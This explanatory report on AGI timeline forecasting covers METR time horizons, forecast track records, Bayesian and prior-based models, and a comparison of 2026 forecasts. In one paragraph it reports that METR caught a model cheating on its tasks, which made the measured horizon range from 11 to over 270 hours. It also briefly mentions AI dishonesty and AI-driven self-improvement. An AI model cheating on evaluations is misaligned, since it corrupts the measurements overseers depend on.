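The earliest and latest dates are only twenty months apart. Errors in the starting value matter even less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which shifts the date by about four months, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% adds seven to twelve months, because the 80% horizons that Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists for recent models are mostly four to ten times shorter than the 50% ones.

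In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks between about two and thirty minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Leading models passed through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so a trend fitted to those years may overstate the pace of progress by an amount that is hard to quantify. However, horizons have kept growing quickly since then.

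Cheating is another problem. In June, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model tested with the same software. According to Metavert, the model's horizon was 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those attempts, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures reliable. The gap between the lowest and highest equals about sixteen months of progress at the current pace, nearly as much as the range of dates in the table.

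It is also unclear what counts as a year-long task. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that people can rarely split a one-hour debugging job between them but nearly always divide a year-long project into parts. If that division works well enough, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to make continued progress on a project of any size, and the 2,000-hour threshold would be too high. Cotra, who now works at METR, doubts that it will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. However, AI agents are cheap and patient enough to do far more planning and record-keeping than a human team would.

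The trend might also steepen. METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own research was probably responsible for most of the change. Outsiders can't check this well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

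If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours after 16 months instead of 20. The same assumption implies infinitely many doublings in 36 months, so it has to fail at some point. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. That conclusion depends on nothing else becoming the bottleneck.

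### Why a total can be smoother than its parts

AI as a whole can follow a smooth trend even if discoveries in each field are irregular. Suppose a field has a 20% chance each year of a breakthrough worth one point. It typically goes several years without progress and then jumps. With 100 such fields, the total rises by 20 points in an average year, and by 16 to 24 points in about two years out of three.

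The calculation assumes the fields are independent. If a shortage of chips slowed all 100 at once, the bad years would no longer cancel out. It also assumes points from different fields add up, so more progress in one can make up for less in another.

New methods can also keep a trend going after old ones stall. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted the speed per dollar of 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century. Over that time, engineers moved from mechanical parts to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and then integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. Kurzweil inferred a general law in which each generation of technology helps build the next, so progress accelerates.

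AI has had a similar change of method. When developers began to doubt how much more they could gain from pretraining alone, they put more effort into reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and the METR trend continued without an obvious break. A specialist in pretraining might well have predicted a slowdown. But each change of method was possible only because someone had a better one nearly ready, and that may not be true next time.

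All of this makes the measured total easier to predict, but it doesn't help predict an ability that AGI needs and the index omits. If AGI needs ten abilities, and the index includes nine that improve steadily but omits a tenth that doesn't, the index will keep rising as predicted and the forecast of AGI's arrival will still be wrong.

One concern about METR's series is that its tasks come mainly from software. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, uses the METR trend to illustrate that software is unusual because an AI system can pose a question, try an idea and test the result thousands of times without touching the physical world. In drug development, AI can screen billions of candidate molecules, but clinical trials still take ten years or more. METR chose tasks that a computer can score. Developers can train their models most easily on such tasks, so METR's series may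 rise faster than AI's ability at other work.

### An average and a minimum give different dates

Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI can be used to compare an average with its parts. They scored ten abilities out of ten points each, so the total is a percentage. The last column below is based on the assumption that each ability keeps improving at the same pace as in the 29 months between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025.

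| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Full marks at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | January 2028 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Already reached |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Already reached |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 | August 2026 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | November 2032 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | Never |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | Never |
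| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | March 2029 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | March 2027 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Never |
| Total | 27 | 57 | January 2029 |

Extrapolating the total score puts AGI in January 2029. The lowest score was zero for both models, so extrapolating the minimum gives no date. The harmonic mean, which suits cases where the weakest ability limits the whole, is also zero for both models. Even if the three abilities that didn't improve are excluded, working memory would delay AGI until late 2032.

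The total can't reach 100 in 2029 if three of its parts don't improve. Mathematics and reading can't contribute any more points, so the total must eventually slow down unless the lagging abilities improve. An average is most misleading as it nears 100, when the easy gains have run out. For example, a system could score 90% and still be unable to remember anything it learned last week.

The "never" in the table deserves little trust because it comes from two models by one company, and a score of zero can hide progress too small to earn a point. Developers may also make a sudden gain in memory once they work on it seriously, as they did in reasoning, where the score rose from zero to seven. The table is more useful for choosing which abilities to watch than for predicting when AGI will arrive.

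### How uneven the latest systems are

Newer tests suggest that even the latest systems are weak at work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports results from METR's November update, which included tasks without a clear right answer. When models designed new AI tests for METR, its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own daily work, and none of the models met the standard it expects of an employee. Two of them had the highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

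Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap by comparing horizons extrapolated from that index with figures OpenAI and Google have published about tasks inside their own companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. If horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would be only a year and a half. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts between June and October. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the forecasts, since researchers may hand over harder tasks as models improve, and nobody measured the extrapolated horizons directly. Still, a company's own work is closer than a set of self-contained exercises to what AGI would have to do.

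METR itself expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. It has found similar exponential trends in other areas, though with longer or shorter horizons, so the earlier extrapolation can be repeated for a weak area. If AGI must be able to do year-long tasks in every area, and the weakest area's horizon is about two and a half minutes, 1,000 times shorter than software's, that area needs about ten more doublings than software does.

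If the time horizon in the weak area also doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches a year in mid-2031 instead of May 2028. If it doubles once a year, it gets there in 2042. Some measures of AI do improve that slowly. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models that had to answer without written reasoning, and found that their horizon was about three minutes and had doubled roughly yearly since 2019. The restriction is artificial, since models can normally reason in writing, but the result shows that two trends for the same models can differ greatly. If AGI is defined as requiring every ability, the pace of the slowest necessary area matters far more than whether software's doubling time is 89 or 131 days.

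### How forecasts for 2025 and 2026 turned out

The target dates of some trend forecasts have now passed. Between November 2024 and January 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected predictions from 421 people about where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the results. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised some of the starting values.

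| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine-learning problems (RE-Bench; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 55%, or 72% with o3 | 88% | 81% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2%, or 24% with o3 | 40% | 41% |
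| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, with cybersecurity the main exception. Epoch AI's reviewer thinks some forecasters erred there because they reasoned about how hard the test was instead of extrapolating from its past scores. The forecasters' 80% intervals were fairly well calibrated on the benchmarks, containing the right answer between 70% and 87% of the time, but on revenue they contained it only 58% of the time.

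These forecasters were much worse at predicting effects outside the benchmarks. They underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern more than threefold. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure, but many forecasters also assumed revenue would double or triple each year, when it grew nearly fivefold. If revenue is a guide to usefulness, what benchmarks don't measure doesn't always make AI less useful than its scores suggest.

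A jump in performance can break a trend, as happened on FrontierMath. By the end of 2024, a year before the date being forecast, scores had already passed the median forecast made before o3. Forecasts made after o3 were somewhat too high. The median across the whole survey was almost exactly right, partly by luck.

People with short AGI timelines did not clearly predict 2025's benchmark results better than people with longer ones, although that year's rapid progress might have been expected to favor them. Epoch AI compared those who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 with those who expected it later. HLMI here meant machines that do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than people, although the review describes it as every task. The group with longer timelines scored slightly better on average, 0.059 against −0.014, on a scale where individuals ranged from about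 −6 to 2, but a difference that size could easily be chance (*p* = 0.39).

This result is less surprising than it looks, because someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think AGI is decades away if they believe it needs things the benchmarks don't measure. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, two forecasters whose timelines differ largely for this reason. A year of accurate benchmark forecasts can't settle that disagreement. The survey also included few real sceptics. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so most of the "long" timelines would count as short in AI Impacts' surveys.

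Extending the trend has sometimes produced better forecasts than expecting a sudden jump. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, looked back at arguments that models might reach an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of a little over two hours, or three and a half hours on METR's later set of tasks. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been only somewhat faster than the historical trend.

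Cotra's own forecast for 2026 is the best-documented case. In January she predicted a METR time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. She had started from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours and extended a trend of slightly under two doublings a year, then added a little in case progress had sped up. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and by March she thought the true horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

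The time horizon reported in November, about 40 hours, is near the top of her original range and well short of her revised guess. This comparison is rough because the set of tasks is new, and stronger models may appear before the year ends. A mechanical extrapolation from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to GPT-6 Astra ten months later would have done about as well. METR's doubling time since 2023 implied a horizon of 25 hours, its doubling time since 2024 implied 53, and the long-run trend since 2019 implied only 15.

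## How forecasters allow for knowledge that may still be missing

Forecasters can't plot a trend for an idea that no one has had yet. A forecaster who suspects that AGI needs such an idea can make one forecast assuming it does and another assuming it doesn't, then average the two, weighting each by how likely its assumption seems.

### Two cases and a weight

Let *w* be the probability that current methods are enough for AGI, meaning that developers only have to refine and enlarge what they already have. Then:

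P(AGI by year *t*) = *w* × P(AGI by *t* if current methods are enough) + (1 − *w*) × P(AGI by *t* if further results are needed)

Suppose that if current methods are enough, the wait for AGI is exponentially distributed and averages five years. The chance of AGI within ten years is then 1 − e<sup>−10/5</sup>, or 86%. Suppose that otherwise AGI needs three independent results from other fields, which researchers pursue at the same time, and that the wait for each is also exponentially distributed but averages 15 years. Each result then has a 49% chance of arriving within ten years, so the chance that all three do is 12%.

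A forecaster who sets *w* at 0.6 gets 0.6 × 86% + 0.4 × 12%, or about 56%, while setting it at 0.3 gives about 34%. The table also covers the cases where AGI needs one further result or six, and gives the median wait.

| Further results needed if current methods aren't enough | *w* = 0.6: chance within ten years | *w* = 0.6: median wait | *w* = 0.3: chance within ten years | *w* = 0.3: median wait |
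|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 71% | 5 years | 60% | 7 years |
| Three | 56% | 8 years | 34% | 17 years |
| Six | 52% | 9 years | 27% | 25 years |

At *w* = 0.6, raising the number of required results from three to six lowers the ten-year probability by only four points, because three results were already unlikely to arrive in time. The case in which AGI needs three results contributed only about five of the 56 points. In this example, the forecast depends more on whether AGI needs results from other fields at all than on whether it needs three or six. Going from one result to three makes a larger difference, because a single result has nearly an even chance of arriving within the ten years.

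The number of missing results affects the median much more when *w* is below one half. At *w* = 0.3, the case where current methods are enough can contribute at most 30 of the 50 percentage points needed to reach the median. The rest must come from the slow case, so going from three missing results to six moves the median eight years later. A forecaster who thinks current methods will probably fall short therefore has good reason to study how many results are missing, while one who thinks they will probably be enough can mostly ignore the question when estimating a median.

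Two cases, one where AGI needs only more work with current methods and one where it needs a set of discoveries from other sciences, may be too few. AGI might instead need one new training method that machine-learning researchers could find by themselves. The formula works with any number of cases as long as their weights add up to one.

### Changing the weight as evidence comes in

The weight *w* is a judgement, but forecasters can commit in advance to how evidence will change it. Suppose they choose a milestone for the next two years, such as an AI system that learns an office job over several months as well as a new employee does. They give it a 90% chance if current methods are enough for AGI and a 50% chance if they aren't. If developers reach the milestone, Bayes' rule gives:

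new *w* = (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.73

With the two cases otherwise unchanged, the ten-year probability rises from 56% to about 66%. If developers miss the milestone, *w* falls to 0.06/0.26, or 0.23, and the ten-year probability drops to 29%. Failure changes the forecast almost three times as much as success does, because success was likely in both cases, while failure would be very unlikely if current methods were enough.

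Even an impressive milestone doesn't change *w* if it is equally likely in both cases. Many benchmarks may be like this, including those in AI Digest's survey, which people with longer and shorter timelines predicted about equally well. Forecasters can also count the same evidence several times. Three independent milestones like the one above would raise *w* to 0.90, but three software tests are hardly independent, since a system that passes one will probably pass the others.

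Each year that passes without AGI is also evidence that current methods are not enough. If they were enough and the average wait was five years, there would be a 63% chance of AGI within five years. If five years passed without AGI or any other relevant news, *w*, the probability that current methods are enough, would fall from 0.6 to 0.36.

### Davidson's prior

Some forecasts start from how long ambitious research usually takes. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagined someone who had been isolated since AI research began in 1956. Once a year, this person heard only how much effort and computing power the field was using and that AGI hadn't arrived. Davidson asked what that person should have believed in 2021 about when AGI would arrive. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

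The simplest version treats each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. If the chance in the first year was 1 in *N*, and *n* years have since gone by without success, then:

chance of AGI within the next *m* years = *m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Setting *N* to 2 gives a classic rule by the mathematician Laplace. After 64 years of failure, the rule gives a 16/81 chance, or about 20%, of AGI in the following 16 years, up to 2036. But it implies that AI's founders had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year, which is absurd. Davidson preferred an *N* of about 300, which implies a 25% chance in the first century of research and a 4% chance between 2021 and 2036.

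He based this figure on comparisons with other research, such as how long scientific fields have taken to achieve their central aims and how often mathematicians settle well-known conjectures. He considered all of these arguments fairly weak and thought values of *N* from 100 to 1,000 were reasonable. The probability of artificial general intelligence by 2036 is 9% if *N* is 100 and 1.5% if *N* is 1,000.

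Breadth affects the forecast mainly through *N*. Davidson started with a chance as low as 1 in 300 partly because he thought AGI was especially conjunctive, meaning that it needs many abilities or breakthroughs. He didn't calculate how much of the figure was due to breadth.

He also built a version in which AGI requires several independent achievements, each with its own unknown difficulty. Surprisingly, this raises the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements, and to 6.9% with a hundred. The probability rises because he kept the chance of success in the first century at about 25%. If AGI needs many achievements, it was very unlikely in the 1950s and 1960s, so more of that 25% has to fall in later decades.

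The calculation assumes only that at least one achievement is still missing, not how many. In an appendix, Davidson shows what happens if the forecaster claims to know the number, returning to Laplace's generous starting point for each achievement.

| Independent achievements still missing in 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Chance of AGI by 2120 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 61% |
| Two | 4% | 37% |
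| Three | 0.8% | 22% |

Davidson illustrated how strong the independence assumption is by supposing that AGI required a thousand achievements and researchers had already managed 997 of them. The results would be the same as if AGI had required only the remaining three, because independence rules out learning from the earlier successes. A forecaster who believes that AGI is broad should therefore be more careful about claiming that several unrelated parts are missing than about claiming that it has many parts, since only the first claim greatly lowers the forecast.

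His final estimate was a weighted mixture. He gave 30% to each of three versions, which measured effort in calendar years, researchers' work and computing power, and 10% to AGI being impossible. He then reduced the weight of any version that had expected AGI by 2020. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with low and high estimates of 1% and 18%. If AGI hadn't arrived by the end of 2025, the 8% would fall to 4.6%.

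Those numbers, by design, leave out everything AI systems can do, so they are a poor forecast for someone who has seen the systems of 2026. They could still be useful for the case where current methods aren't enough and nobody knows what is missing. With an *N* of 300 and 70 years of failure, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/379, or about 3%. Using this instead of the 12% in the earlier example lowers the overall forecast at *w* = 0.6 from 56% to 53%.

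### The AI Futures Project's allowances

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, relies almost entirely on the evidence that Davidson left out. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts a series of milestones. An early one is the "Automated Coder", an AI system so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group defines AGI as a later milestone, "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

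At first the group predicted when the Automated Coder would arrive by extending the trend in METR's time horizons. METR's tasks are tidier than a programmer's real job, so an AI system might need to handle very long ones before it could replace programmers. The group allowed for this by setting a high threshold. One member, Daniel Kokotajlo, originally required an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person three years. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he cut the task length to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At his estimated doubling time of four months, cutting the threshold to a third brings the date forward by only about six months.

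The group came to see the threshold as a serious weakness, since it was unclear what time horizon, if any, would be enough. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other methods. One extends AI companies' revenue. The other, which they trust most, extends "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up the work of software engineers at those companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extend the uplift minus one:

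time left = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>((final uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a final uplift of 20. These estimates give 5 × log<sub>2</sub>(19), or about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. Kokotajlo treated an uplift of 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible present value. Starting from that value would delay the date to spring 2030.

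Uplift reflects some of the gap between benchmarks and real work that time horizons miss. If models write good code but misunderstand what a project is for, engineers lose time correcting them and the uplift is smaller. However, uplift figures rely heavily on people's impressions. Anthropic's employees put their uplift at about 4 in April, twice Kokotajlo's estimate.

The group also explicitly adjusts its forecasts for what its model omits. Halstead thought a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035 were too confident, so he lowered them to 60% and 80%. His reasons included "unknown unknowns" and the possibility that poor judgement or dishonesty in AI systems would hold them back even as their technical skill improved. Some considerations pointed the other way, such as signs that models were already good at choosing which research to pursue.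 The reductions are equivalent to a one-in-seven chance that some missing requirement rules out an Automated Coder by the 2030 date, and about a one-in-nine chance by the 2035 date.

Lifland also moved his forecast later, partly because data might be a worse bottleneck than the model assumes. He had made a larger adjustment of this kind to the group's earlier model. That model gave December 2028 for a similar milestone, but he chose 2030, which he now thinks was closer to the truth. This is some evidence that allowing for unknown problems is worthwhile, though neither date has arrived.

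All of these adjustments concern coding. For the step from the Automated Coder to AGI, Halstead allowed for hidden bottlenecks by requiring the step to take at least six months in a quarter of the model's simulations. This allowance is far smaller than Davidson's, which is measured in centuries. The group can justify it only by assuming that AI will do most of the remaining research, including any that now belongs to other fields.

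Recent news has made the group more confident in that assumption. In November, after METR estimated the speed-up at Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all its human ones than have the world's best human team without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

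### Erdil's case for a longer wait

Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, made the most detailed recent argument for a later date in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). Erdil's median estimate was that remote work would be fully automated in about 20 years, with a 30% chance of this happening within ten.

People around the world earn roughly $20 trillion a year from work they could do remotely, and one forecaster took this as the revenue AI would generate once it could do all of that work. This threshold allows for breadth without a list of abilities or fields, because AI can't earn all of those wages until it can do every remote job. Revenue at NVIDIA, which makes most AI chips, would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing at its average rate.

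Erdil expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000, and thought the growth rate could plausibly fall by about 30% with each doubling. Seven doublings would take seven years if each took one year, but 26 years if the first took one year and each later one took 1/0.7 times as long as the one before.

He also estimated when the world would have enough computing power for the job. If current trends in chip prices continued, $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the processing power of all human brains in 20 years. He thought AI would initially need at least as much computation as the people it replaced, because evolution has had a long time to make brains efficient at everyday work. Arithmetic is an exception, and computers are much better at it because brains never evolved to do it.

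In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu tied their forecasts more directly to missing abilities. Besiroglu said that AI had gained roughly one major ability every three years over the previous decade, such as playing complex games, using language or reasoning, and that each had come with about a thousandfold increase in the computing power used for training. He suggested that to do remote work, AI might still need to stay coherent over very long tasks, act independently, and fully understand images and sound as well as text.

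Those three abilities would take nine years if AI gained one every three years. If each instead required a thousandfold increase in computing power, all three would require a billionfold increase, and Besiroglu thought the world economy could afford only another thousand- to ten-thousandfold increase. On that view, AI would gain one more ability at roughly the old pace, and then progress would slow down.

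Patel objected that reasoning had seemed very hard but turned out to need only a little extra training on top of a language model, so acting independently might be just as easy. Besiroglu replied that reasoning looked easy only because of years of earlier work on chips, data and efficiency. Both could be right about reasoning and still disagree about the date, because the date depends on whether developers have already done the preparatory work for the next ability. Counting abilities is also rather arbitrary. Someone who treated game playing and reasoning as one ability, or split language into several, would calculate a different pace of progress from the same history.

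Besiroglu said he would change his mind substantially if an AI system finished an unfamiliar video game released too recently for its training data to include any advice. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Erdil expected AI to be able to beat any game on the online store Steam by the following year. Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040. In 2025 he had said 2045 for remote work alone, so his forecast has moved at least five years earlier.

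Erdil still accepts the rest of the argument. He doubts that AI systems can speed up their own development enormously while the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed, and he puts the chance of such a speed-up within three years at 10–20%. He thinks many important ideas work only at a large scale, so thousands of brilliant AI researchers could have to wait for the chips to test them.

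### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI in two to three years. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that by AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Hassabis has proposed testing for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity. *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (24matins, 2026) reports that DeepMind still has several technical limitations to overcome, so his early forecast seems to depend on solving those problems quickly.

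DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gives a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026). He defines this as a system that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks that people typically can, a much less demanding standard than reinventing relativity.

Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence capable of overthrowing a government could exist within a year if there is no slowdown. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030, although he has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

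Here are the main forecasts side by side, including the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

| Forecaster | What they are forecasting | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | A typical person's cognitive abilities | 65% before 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | A superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Hassabis | The full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
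| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Nearly all non-physical work, at a professional's 90th percentile | Median of 2050, if it comes this century |

Much of the spread in forecasts comes from different definitions of AGI. Legg's forecast and the panel's are more than twenty years apart, but a system could easily satisfy Legg's definition and fail the panel's. The definition also affects *w*, because current methods are more likely to be enough for an easier target. Two people who agree about every fact could therefore give different forecasts. In the earlier example, setting *w* at 0.9 for Minimal AGI gives it a 79% chance of arriving within ten years, while setting *w* at 0.3 for a system that could do everything, including physical work, gives that system a 34% chance.

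The two rows on AI that outperforms every expert avoid this problem because Kokotajlo and Erdil are forecasting the same event by the same date. Their forecasts of "2027" and "2040" become probabilities of slightly over 50% and about 20%, a smaller gap than the years suggest. Patel had expected a debate but found that they agreed on more than he thought. Most of their remaining disagreement is about whether AI can greatly accelerate its own development without many more chips or much more data. Kokotajlo thinks this is more likely than not, and expects weaknesses such as inefficient learning to disappear quickly once it happens.

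These two forecasters disagree less about whether knowledge is missing than about how fast AI could find it. In the same example, suppose AI makes the three missing results arrive three times as fast, so that each takes 5 years on average instead of 15. The chance that all three arrive within ten years rises from 12% to 65%. The overall forecast becomes 78% at *w* = 0.6 and 71% at *w* = 0.3, so it now depends little on how likely current methods are to be enough. This is how Patel can agree with sceptics about what models lack and still expect superintelligence by 2030.

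If Erdil is right about bottlenecks, the speed-up won't apply to everything. Suppose AI speeds up two of the three results, but the third depends on slow experiments and still takes 15 years on average. At *w* = 0.3, the ten-year probability then falls from 71% to 51%.

Other disagreements are about whether something is missing. LeCun's view that language models can't properly learn a world model from text supports a low *w*, at least if "current methods" means language models. At the other extreme, Forethought's *Broad Timelines* reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in early 2025 that systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030. Without a large speed-up from AI, three missing results averaging 15 years each would have only a 4% chance of all arriving in the six years Amodei allowed. Someone who accepted those figures would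 need a *w* of about 0.9 or more to be 90% confident in Amodei's forecast.

Todd found that a good rule over the previous 18 months was to assume that whatever company leaders predicted for six months ahead would take six to 18 months. Allowing for the same proportional delay turns Hassabis's forecast of two to three years into two to nine years, or 2028 to 2035. But Todd's rule comes from short-range predictions about systems that developers were already building, so it may allow too little delay for a forecast that depends on problems nobody has solved yet.
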